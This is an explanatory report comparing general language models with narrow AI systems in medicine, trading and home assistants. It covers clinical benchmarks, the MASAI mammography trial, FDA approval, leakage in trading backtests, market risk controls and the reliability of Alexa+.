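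Nearly all the systems had lower recall than precision, so completeness strongly affected the ranking. A penalty for excessive length barely changed the order, so long answers alone do not explain the result. But the grader often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor who wants a quick answer about a dose might rank the systems differently. The test also did not score citations, which many doctors value for checking answers.

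The ranking may not carry over to the products doctors use, either. The researchers tested the main systems through automated connections, some of which the companies provided on request. When they typed cases into the products by hand, the scores were lower in every comparison they could make between the two methods. The tests took place at different times, so updates could explain some of the difference.

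### Whose questions?

Vishwanath and others, cited by Zhong and colleagues, found that leading general models beat specialised clinical tools on medical knowledge, agreement with clinicians and real clinical questions. According to a published reply cited in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), limited benchmarks restrict how far that conclusion holds.

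*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found the opposite. Doctors who did not know which system had written each answer rated OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for accuracy, usefulness, completeness and sources.

The source of the questions may explain some of the conflict. The second study used questions from OpenEvidence users, while Vishwanath's real clinical questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT account. In each case, the kind of system whose users had supplied the questions won. People may learn what a tool does well and ask it more questions of that kind. NOHARM avoids this problem because doctors had originally sent its questions to human specialists, but it covers only one kind of consultation.

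### Doctors using a general model

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 doctors, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two under each of three conditions: without AI, with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and with any resource they liked, including clinical AI tools. The order of the conditions varied so that practice would not favour one of them.

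The doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but only modestly, and they still scored below leading models working alone. Some never used the AI, and those who did sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Sending more was not associated with a higher score. The doctors also left many of the model's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. The astronomy questions showed the opposite problem, with agents trusting a weaker specialist too much.

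If the doctors had added every GPT-5.4 recommendation to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or the model. Combining plans can help when omissions are the main problem, because each plan can include what the other misses. But this result is only a calculation, and a doctor would still have to notice which recommendations were wrong. The study also did not randomly assign doctors to a general model or a RAG tool, so we cannot tell from it which helps them more.

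Combining language models sometimes helped too. On average, a model scored 2.6 percentage points higher when it reviewed another model's advice than when it reviewed its own. The choice of final reviewer mattered more, and teams beat the best single model only when a strong model did the final review. These results are more encouraging than those of Marjanović and colleagues, whose mixed pools usually did worse than the best model in the pool. Those systems had to settle on one answer to each question, whereas a reviewer of medical advice can keep a good plan and add what is missing.

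### Medical expertise in the harness

Developers can also specialise the harness. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text before an appointment. AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro with no medical fine-tuning. Its harness took the conversation through five phases, from the first complaint to the closing questions, and kept a running patient summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a note of missing information. Clinical experts helped the developers refine the instructions.

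One hundred patients at a Boston clinic used AMIE up to five days before seeing a doctor or nurse practitioner. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, as determined from medical records eight weeks later, in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Evaluators who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

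The clinicians received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the visit, so their diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE's. The study also excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and known pregnancies. Brodeur and colleagues did not test Gemini without the harness, so they could not measure how much the harness contributed. The study does show that a medical agent can perform well in a real clinic even when its underlying model has not been fine-tuned on medical data.

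### Mammograms: the MASAI trial

The strongest trial evidence here for a narrow medical tool comes from MASAI, a breast cancer screening trial in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

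*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result but before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

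| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The trial tested whether AI would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

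The higher sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early could save lives, or it could lead to treatment for some that would never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel considers a sign of benefit.

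The MASAI trial compared radiologists with and without a narrow tool. It did not include a general-purpose model, so it shows that the narrow tool is useful but not that the task requires one.

A later comparison of software versions suggests that better models may not find many more of the missed cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of Transpara gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. Several other AI systems had similar overall accuracy, which may mean they are near the limit of what a program can read from a mammogram. A larger general model could not find a cancer that does not show on the image. Finding those cancers would require other information, such as a different kind of scan.

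Even a good narrow tool may need local adjustment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes Google's mammography system, which found more cancers than the first human reader on 115,973 past examinations from Britain's National Health Service. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold for suspicious cases because the images or patients were different.

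### Why approval favours narrow products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices in its update of 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that the agency authorised 331 in 2025, more than in any earlier year. The FDA says the list is incomplete because it finds devices mainly by searching for AI-related terms in summaries and classifications.

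MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that none of the medical devices on the market uses generative AI (AI that writes text or creates images) in a regulated way. Accuracy is only one possible reason. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, points out that deep learning suits image-based diagnosis, but the approval process also makes narrow products easier to sell.

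A company that wants to sell a medical device has to state its intended use. For software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans, the input and output are clear, and the company can collect scans with known diagnoses and count the software's errors. If a similar product is already on the market, the company can usually use a route called 510(k). It then has to show "substantial equivalence" to that product, without providing independent evidence of safety and effectiveness, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. A new kind of device with low to moderate risk can use a different route, De Novo. Each De Novo decision gives later products something to claim equivalence to, as BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* notes, so approving one narrow device makes it easier to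 approve similar ones.

A general model that answers any medical question has no such list of earlier products, and its uses are much harder to test. If a regulator wanted 500 cases with known answers for each use, a brain-scan reader would need 500 cases, while a model with 100 intended uses would need 50,000, and perhaps as many again after an update. The general model could take longer to approve even if it were more accurate at every use.

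The FDA discussed these difficulties in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Open-ended inputs, variable outputs and changes to the model, instructions or sources all make it harder to confine a product to its intended use (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*). Device makers may also know little about a general model from another company (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Under one proposal, the FDA could receive a file about such a model, but this would not authorise the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

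A company can build a product on a general model and seek approval for one job. The product's permitted use would then be narrow, even if the model could do much more. The FDA is also considering assessing products much as hospitals evaluate doctors and decide what work they may do, along with more monitoring after products go on sale. This could make approval easier for products with many uses. The agency took comments until 19 October 2026 and has not yet turned these ideas into rules.

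Approval is also weak evidence that a narrow device helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared by early December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Few narrow devices therefore have evidence comparable to that from the MASAI trial.

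The list also doesn't show which systems doctors use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA regulates only some health-care AI as medical devices. Wu and colleagues cite a survey in which 66% of American doctors used language models, which no approved device yet uses. A hospital may therefore need a narrow product for a regulated job such as flagging scans, while its doctors already ask general models for advice.

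## Trading: backtests, live tests and market rules

Financial regulators require automatic limits on orders, whatever system chose the trades. Unlike the FDA, which decides whether a company may sell a device that reads brain scans, they do not usually approve the trading model itself. They leave the rest of the trading system's design to the firm.

### Five jobs in one system

A trading system has to read information, forecast prices, choose how much of each asset to hold, execute the orders and limit the risk. Jackson Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested agents that divide these jobs as follows:

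1. Reading: after every fifth market close, ordinary code collects prices and headlines for 56 large American companies and scores the tone of the news with a list of financial words.
2. Forecasting and choosing positions: a general language model reads all this and replies with orders, such as raising one company's share of the account to 8%.
3. Executing: a program fills the orders at the next day's opening price and deducts trading costs.
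4. Limiting risk: the program allows at most ten stocks at once and no order above 1% of a stock's average daily volume.

General models are well suited to reading. When Wang replaced the word list with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to score the headlines, the scores' rank correlation with the next day's returns rose from 0.005 to 0.021 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Only the model's correlation was clearly above zero. But a trader who followed its scores would have had to replace 82% of the top-ranked stocks every day, and a cost of 0.027% per trade would have cancelled the gain.

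Narrow programs still handle execution, partly for speed. Programs that compete for the same price react in microseconds, while a language model usually needs a second or more to write a reply. The agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) make decisions every five minutes to four hours. Orders also have to be exact. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that language models sometimes miscalculated the number of shares or broke the required format. Reasoning models made fewer arithmetic errors but more format errors. In that benchmark, ordinary code converts dollar amounts into shares and sends a decision back if the account doesn't have enough money.

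### BloombergGPT

The financial data company Bloomberg built a language model for finance, presented in *BloombergGPT* (2023). The model had 50 billion parameters, according to *Several categories of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023). Bloomberg trained it on a mixture of general and financial text, including news, company filings, press releases and its own data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) reports that the model was tested on 5 public financial tasks, 12 internal ones and 42 general ones.

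*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that BloombergGPT did best among models of similar size and was far ahead at judging the sentiment of financial text. Overall, it trailed Google's PaLM, which had about ten times as many parameters, and BLOOM, which had 3.5 times as many. Training on financial text thus made up for some of the difference in size.

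Those rivals are now obsolete, and researchers who tested trading agents in 2025 and 2026 built them on general models. The same shift happened in medicine, where developers found less and less benefit in fine-tuning language models on medical text. Bloomberg did not release its model, so the trading researchers' choice does not prove that general models read financial text better.

### Forecasting: general models against models trained on markets

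Time-series foundation models are general-purpose models that forecast numbers instead of writing text. Developers train them on many kinds of sequences so that one model can continue a series it has never seen. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025; revised November 2026) compared them with models trained on daily stock returns from 94 countries and regions over 34 years.

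Each model forecast the next day's returns. A simulated portfolio then bought the American stocks with the highest forecast returns and bet against those with the lowest. The table gives results for models given data from the previous 512 trading days. The Sharpe ratio is the average annual return above the interest on cash, divided by the volatility (the standard deviation of annual returns).

| Model | Annual return before costs | Sharpe ratio before costs |
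|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, a set of decision trees trained on market data | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, a large general model, as released | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| The same, fine-tuned on market data | close to 0 | at most 0.07 |
| A small Chronos, trained only on market data | 36.8% | 5.42 |

The small model trained on market data did much better than the large general one, and fine-tuning the large one removed most of its value. A few other general models ranked stocks better, and one came close to CatBoost, but none was consistent, so narrow models stayed ahead on this task.

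More data still helped the narrow models. TimesFM, another design, reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62 after Rahimikia and colleagues trained it from scratch on returns from around the world and on company characteristics. Adding artificial series brought similar gains, so the amount and variety of data seem to matter, not just their financial content. This supports Sutton's case for learning from more data, but not the idea that one general model will replace the narrow ones.

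An investor could not expect to earn these returns after trading costs. CatBoost predicted the direction of returns correctly only about 51% of the time, and the portfolio earned its return by spreading that small advantage over many stocks and trading every day. Replacing the whole portfolio each day at a cost of 0.2% would cost about 50% a year, more than CatBoost's entire return. In the study's own calculations, some models stayed profitable at 0.2%, but every model in the cost tables lost money at 0.4%.

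### Why backtests mislead

A backtest runs a trading system on past prices as if they were still to come, but a language model may already know what happened. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements and got the direction right 75% of the time. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

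Researchers try to prevent this by hiding company names and dates. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a model recommended buying more of a Chinese stock when it could see the ticker symbol. Given the same numbers without the symbol, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. The recommendation evidently came from the symbol and whatever the model associated with it. But memory does not always raise returns. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better with the real names, even though the model could recall the period when asked directly.

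Backtests of any system can also mislead if they match news to prices by date alone. If a company publishes good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes, such a backtest would let the system buy at the 16:00 price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock after good earnings headlines and bet against it after bad ones. The rule gained 0.32% per trade with headlines matched by date, but lost 0.067% with the true publication times.

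The choice of stocks can also introduce information from the future. Wang's list consists of 56 companies that are large today, so equal holdings in them gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose developers included only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods. Developers of another system chose the risk setting that produced the highest return in the test itself.

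Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies. None fully documented when its information became available, what the model might have remembered, how stocks and settings were chosen, or what trading cost. Ten studies used real prices and gave complete dates, but eight of those had no continuous test as long as a year. Poor documentation does not prove that a result is wrong, but trading costs alone can change it a great deal. In one reproduction of a published system, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after the researchers deducted trading costs.

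### Agents on data from after their training

Researchers can avoid the memory problem by testing a model on data from after its training. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) lets models invest imaginary money as real prices and news arrive. StockBench and Wang's benchmark instead replay recent months.

| | StockBench | LiveTradeBench, stocks | Wang's benchmark, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 3 March to 30 June 2025 | 18 August to 24 October 2025 | 2 January to 11 November 2026 |
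| Trading days | 82 | 50 | 217 |
| Models | 13 | 21 | 6 |
| Trading costs | None | None | Deducted |
| Models' average returns | −2.8% to 2.5% | 1.8% to 6.3% (one run each) | −0.6% to 8.1% |
| Baseline | 0.4%, from holding the same stocks | None in the results table | 12.1%, from an S&P 500 fund |

StockBench states in its summary that most models struggled to beat the baseline, but 8 of the 13 in its results table did. They led by at most 2.1 percentage points before trading costs, and the returns of one leading model, Kimi-K2, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs. Over other dates, all the agents trailed the baseline in a falling market and beat it in a rising one.

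All 21 models in LiveTradeBench made money on stocks, but this is hard to interpret without a figure for the market as a whole. They also bet on events such as a ceasefire or a recession through the prediction market Polymarket, where 17 lost money and the worst lost 58%. A model's place in a popular ranking of general ability was almost unrelated to its stock returns, with a rank correlation of 0.05.

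In Wang's 2026 test, three models had training data that ended before the test period began. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 7.2%, Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 6.3% and the small Llama 3.2 3B lost 0.6%. A simple rule that follows price trends gained 19.0% under the same costs. In 2022, the same rule lost 5.9%. All six models lost less than the market or made a small gain that year, mainly because they held a lot of cash.

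To separate stock picking from the general level of risk, Wang fitted a standard equation to each run:

return above cash = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

The b terms measure how much the portfolio moved with the market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. Alpha is the average return left after accounting for these movements, which may reflect skill in choosing stocks. None of the 91 runs, which also covered 2020 and 2022, had an alpha clearly different from zero. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' trades did about as well as trades in a random stock from the same industry.

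Reading the news did not help the agents either. Removing all the headlines changed returns by −0.3 points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7. These agents used small and medium-sized models, so the strongest models might do better. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading decisions with several frontier models and found no significant difference in the quality of the models' choices, but that comparison covers only short-term crypto trading.

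### How long a test has to be

Most of these tests are too short to detect moderate skill. The t-statistic measures how many standard errors separate an average from zero. Over a test of T years, the standard error of the average annual return is roughly the volatility divided by √T, so:

t ≈ average excess return / (volatility / √T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

Researchers usually look for a t of about 2. Chance alone would produce a t above 2 or below -2 about one time in twenty. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would need four years to reach a t of 2. After three months, its t would be only 0.5.

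The best stock result in LiveTradeBench was GPT-4.1's Sharpe ratio of 2.64. Over fifty trading days, about a fifth of a year, that gives a t-statistic of about 1.2, and this was the best of 21 models. The Sharpe ratio also compares the model's return with cash, which a fund that simply holds the market can beat in a good year. A test for skill has to use the model's return above the market instead, and that is usually smaller.

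The longer tests have the same problem. Wang estimated that the 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio of a typical run of about a year was 3.9 wide, almost exactly what the formula implies. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than half the gap between the best and worst models of 2026. Finding no significant alpha therefore does not rule out modest skill in any single run. The average over all runs is better evidence, and it is slightly below zero.

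General models are also harder to test. A clean test can use only data from after the model's training data end, so testing must start again with every new backbone. GPT-5.6 Luna's training data end in February 2026, which left less than nine months of clean data by 11 November. Developers are likely to replace a model long before it has four years of clean data. Rahimikia and colleagues could test the same method over many years because they could train a separate narrow model for each year on earlier data alone. An investor who wants proof before risking money may therefore need the narrow model, even if a general one forecasts equally well.

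### Why market data grows less usefully

A trading firm has only one history to learn from, unlike a company with cars on the road. Recording every trade instead of daily prices would give it many more numbers but no more financial crises to learn from. The largest training set in the study by Rahimikia and colleagues had 1.7 billion numbers, while Chinchilla trained on over 800 times as many tokens. Under the scaling formula, more computation cannot make up for the missing data.

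Traders also weaken the patterns they use. If a stock reliably rose every Friday, traders would buy it on Thursday, raising Thursday's price until little of the Friday gain remained. A stop sign, by contrast, doesn't change as more cars learn to recognise it. Public news also loses its value as traders act on it. Wang found that after bad earnings news, a stock did 0.79 percentage points worse than the market between the close on the date of the news and the next day's close. Measured from the next opening price, at which an agent could trade, the difference was 0.08 points.

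A better general model may give a trading firm only a brief advantage, because its rivals can usually buy access to the same model. A lasting advantage requires something rivals lack, such as private data or faster execution.

### Risk limits outside the model

An agent that cannot forecast prices can still avoid large losses by holding less of a risky asset. Barton and several of his co-authors work for DX Research Group, which runs trading agents for its users. They examined 6,400 positions that agents opened and closed in June and July 2026, mostly in practice accounts at live crypto-exchange prices. The typical position was worth five times the money behind it, so a 20% fall in price would have used up all of that money.

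The agents used this fivefold leverage in both calm and volatile markets. In the most volatile sixth of cases, prices moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest sixth, and the share of positions the system forcibly closed rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. A narrow program could set the leverage by dividing it by the relative size of price moves. If fivefold leverage is right for the calmest sixth, then 5 / 5.7, or about 0.9 times, would carry the same risk in the most volatile sixth.

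The company told agents to calculate how far the price could move before a forced closure, but this did not help. Agents stated the figure for 45% of new positions and chose the same sizes anyway. Those positions ended in forced closure more often than the others (5.8% against 1.2%), perhaps because agents did the calculation when they were already planning an aggressive trade. Barton and colleagues conclude that the code that handles the order should enforce the limit, and de Macedo makes a similar argument about harnesses in general.

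Explicit instructions can work better. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain markets, the share of its portfolio in stocks fell by about 30 percentage points on average, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. The cash rule gave the model a limit to follow, whereas the calculation left the size of the trade up to the model. However, only a program that blocks orders can guarantee a limit. Results also depend on the agent framework, the software around the model. In live tests of stock and crypto trading, *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that results varied more between frameworks than between the underlying models.

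### Required checkers and the Knight Capital loss

American law requires such programs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to maintain controls that systematically limit its financial risk, including risk from customers who trade through its connection. According to *Market Access*, a guide from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, the rule also protects other traders and the stability of the financial system.

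Knight Capital, a large American broker, had inadequate controls of this kind when its order router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The router, an ordinary program that sends orders to exchanges, was processing 212 small customer orders. A fault kept it from registering that the orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's order against the company. By the time it stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, Courthouse News reports.

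Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute while the router ran. A person watching the screen would have had very little time to understand the problem and stop it, but a program that compared shares sent to the market with shares customers had ordered could have stopped the router almost at once. The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed the ones it had. The company paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule.

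The router was a narrow, hand-written system, so replacing a general model with conventional code does not remove the need for a separate checker. Knight was already subject to the rule, which cannot prevent losses if a firm's controls do not work. Even a working limit stops only orders that break it, so an agent can still lose money steadily through small, permitted trades.

European rules similarly require firms that trade by algorithm to have trading limits and systems that prevent incorrect orders, as A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls* explains. A separate regulation specifies the checks before each trade. The European Securities and Markets Authority (2026) issued guidance on these controls in February, partly in response to the growing use of AI. The authority counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any detail of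 the order beyond its routing, even when people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. On that reading, a firm whose language model chooses the price or quantity would need the controls even if a human trader approved every order.

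## Phones and home assistants: developers' accounts and independent tests

A mistake by a home assistant usually does far less harm than a bad trade, and companies don't need a regulator's approval to change how their home assistants work. In 2025 and 2026, Amazon and Google began replacing assistants made of narrow programs with ones built on general language models. Many customers had used the old versions for years and could compare the two at home.

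### The older pipeline

An older assistant handled a request such as "set a timer for ten minutes" in four steps:

1. A speech recogniser turned the sound into text.
2. A classifier matched the text to one entry in a fixed list of request types, in this case "set a timer".
3. Another program found the details this type of request needs, in this case "ten minutes".
4. An ordinary program started the timer.

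In Digitpatrox's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), a repost of a Verge article, the computer scientist Mark Riedl calls such systems "template matchers". After "play radio", for example, the assistant expects a station name.

The method suited timers because the assistant had only one detail to find, and the same words led to the same action every time. It handled open requests poorly. "It's dark in here" names neither a device nor an action, so the assistant could respond only if a developer had prepared for that sentence. Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa at Amazon, recalls in *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* that comedy writers built a database of jokes and replies for small talk.

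### One request through Alexa+

Amazon opened its new assistant, Alexa+, to some users in March 2025 and released it across the United States in February 2026, according to BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* (2026). Alexa+ still uses specialised programs, but a language model now chooses among them. Amazon groups them into "experts", which Retail Dive describes as sets of systems, instructions and APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), each for a particular kind of request.

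Three Amazon employees explained the design at a conference, and Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published a machine transcript of their talk. Their main example was a request for a warning if a dog had not eaten by noon. "Dim the lights when the film starts" would take much the same path:

1. On hearing the word "Alexa", the system starts to look up the device and the user's account, before the user says anything more.
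2. A speech recogniser turns the request into text.
3. The system adds the context the language model will need, such as a list of the lights in the home.
4. The model chooses an expert. The word "when" suggests one that handles routines, which are if-then rules, instead of one that switches lights immediately.
5. The model chooses one of that expert's functions, such as creating a new routine.
6. It fills in the values: which event should trigger the routine, which lights to dim and how far. The user gave no brightness, so the model has to pick one or ask.
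7. Ordinary code saves the routine. When the television later reports that a film has started, code can dim the lights without calling the language model again.

The old Alexa could run routines too, but users had to build them from menus in an app. The last step also depends on another company, whose television or streaming app has to send Alexa a signal that the film has started.

Luu Tran, an Alexa engineer, considers the choice of expert the hardest and most important step, because later steps can rarely repair a mistake there. Errors also add up across steps. If the choices in steps 4, 5 and 6 were each right 99% of the time, and their errors were independent, about 97% of requests would succeed. A household that gave 20 commands a day would then have about four failures a week.

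Ordinary code could catch some of these errors. In Tran's example, a model invents 67 speakers in a home that has five. A program can reject a call to a speaker that doesn't exist, but it cannot detect a call to a real speaker that the user didn't mean.

The engineers also had trouble deciding what information to give the model. At first they added an example call whenever they found a bug, but the growing pile of examples made the model less accurate, and they removed many of them. A list of lamps helped with lighting requests but led to more mistakes with music requests. People therefore still had to decide which information the general model should get for each kind of request. Tran gave no accuracy figures for these effects.

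### A second or two to answer

Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa's AI, said in the same talk that the assistant has to answer a spoken request within a second or two. This limit rules out much of what makes general models accurate on hard problems, such as writing thousands of tokens of reasoning. Tran reported that Amazon's models took at least a hundred times as long to write a token as to read one, so the company turned off written reasoning in the live system.

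Calling the model less often saved the most time. Engineers combined sequences of small functions into larger ones, so the model had fewer choices to make.

Amazon also runs two models at once on some requests. A small, fast model guesses the right expert, and the system starts work on that guess while a larger model makes its own choice. If the two disagree, the system discards the early work. Like Waymo's pairing of a fast encoder with a slower vision-language model, this gets some of the benefit of a large model without always waiting for it. Starting early is safe only for harmless or reversible actions, such as looking up a playlist, and not for actions like booking a taxi.

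Some requests never need a language model, and Tran gives "Alexa, stop" as an example. He also suggests that a smaller, purpose-built model can answer questions about a school timetable that a parent has emailed to Alexa. Rausch says Alexa uses more than 70 models. In most of these cases, a large general model could do the job but would be too slow or expensive. Amazon's engineers describe these as lessons from live use, but they published no measurements that would let others check how much each model helps.

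### Did simple commands get worse?

Several reviewers found the new assistants less reliable at simple tasks than the old ones. The Verge's reviewer wrote in December 2025 that the old Alexa and Google Assistant had nearly always turned on the lights if she used the exact name. She found the new assistants less consistent with lights, timers, music and routines. Her Alexa-controlled coffee machine often failed to run a saved routine, and Alexa+ gave a different explanation almost every time.

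In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet*, a German reviewer gave Alexa+ a command naming a lamp and a brightness, and it tried to turn up the heating. The reviewer went back to the old version after a week. BGR's *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* describes a user who asked Alexa+ to turn off a light in ten minutes, but it kept creating and confirming a one-time routine instead of scheduling the action. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), Alexa+ took weeks to recognise a motorised kitchen curtain that Apple's older Siri operated without trouble.

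The Consumer Reports reviewer still preferred Alexa+ overall. It understood "turn on the light over the sink", switched on the fan when he said the bathroom was damp, and carried out several commands from one sentence. It also understood his five-year-old son, who had regularly confused the old Alexa. Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review* also praised its handling of combined commands. In The Indian Express' *The smart home never quite worked. Now it's getting an AI reboot*, a New York Times columnist found some of the set-up faster, but some features did not work at all.

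None of these reviewers published a count of successes and failures. A tester would have to give two assistants about 770 commands each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 97% success rate and a 99% one. People are also more likely to post when their lights fail than when they work. Dhruv Jain of the University of Michigan told The Verge that his research had also found newer assistants less reliable, but the article includes no figures. The failures occurred in several unrelated homes, but nobody outside the companies knows how common they are.

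Riedl offers two explanations. Language models generate their output partly at random, so the same command can lead to different actions on different days. They also must write a complete function call, whereas the old systems only filled in a blank. Jain doubts that the new technology will ever be as accurate as the old on simple commands. That may be too pessimistic, because developers can reduce the randomness, check the format of each call and send familiar commands to an ordinary program. Riedl expects reliability to improve, but points out that an assistant with no randomness would be worse at conversation and telling bedtime stories.

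Which assistant fails less often also depends on how people phrase their commands. If the old one carries out 99% of commands worded exactly as it expects and no others, while the new one carries out 96% of all commands, the old one is better only for someone who gets the wording right at least 97% of the time. Many long-time users probably do, since they have learned the phrases that work, but their guests and children may not. The assistants also fail in different ways, and the mobiFlip reviewer preferred hearing the old Alexa say it could not help to having a new assistant change the wrong thing.

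A later test suggests that speed has improved more than reliability. VirasoroVirtual's *Alexa Plus* (2026) describes a year of using Alexa+ at home. The tester is probably The Verge's reviewer again, since this home also has a Bosch coffee machine. Waits for timers and general questions had fallen from 10–15 seconds to 3–5 seconds, which is still longer than Rupanagudi's target. The coffee machine remained unreliable. She had also spent months deleting old routines and duplicate devices and rebuilding her smart home from scratch, so the software may not account for all of the improvement.

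### Keeping the old system alongside the new one

A developer can also keep the narrow system for commands it handles well. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes this design in the project's open-source home-automation software. The software's own assistant, Assist, carries out a command such as "add milk to my shopping list". If the user then says only "add rice", a language model takes over. The model can see Assist's recent commands, so it can work out that the rice belongs on the same list.

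Google also divides the work, but expects the division to be temporary. It has replaced Google Assistant in the home with two systems based on its general model Gemini. Anish Kattukaran, Google's head of product for home devices, told The Verge that a tightly constrained version was in charge for now, and that the company eventually wanted the more powerful Gemini Live to run everything.

Google's *Gemini for Home* gives examples such as "turn off the lights everywhere except my bedroom", which would be awkward for a template matcher. These are Google's descriptions, not test results. According to Forkast, two hosts of The Verge's podcast felt that Gemini for Home was slower than its predecessor.

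### Apple's models on the phone and in the cloud

Phone designers have more reason than smart speaker designers to run a small model on the device, because a phone runs on a battery rather than mains power, has limited memory and stores many of its owner's private messages. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes one such model, with about 3 billion parameters, and a larger one for servers. By contrast, Creative Strategies' *Alexa+* reports that Amazon processes all Alexa+ requests in its cloud.

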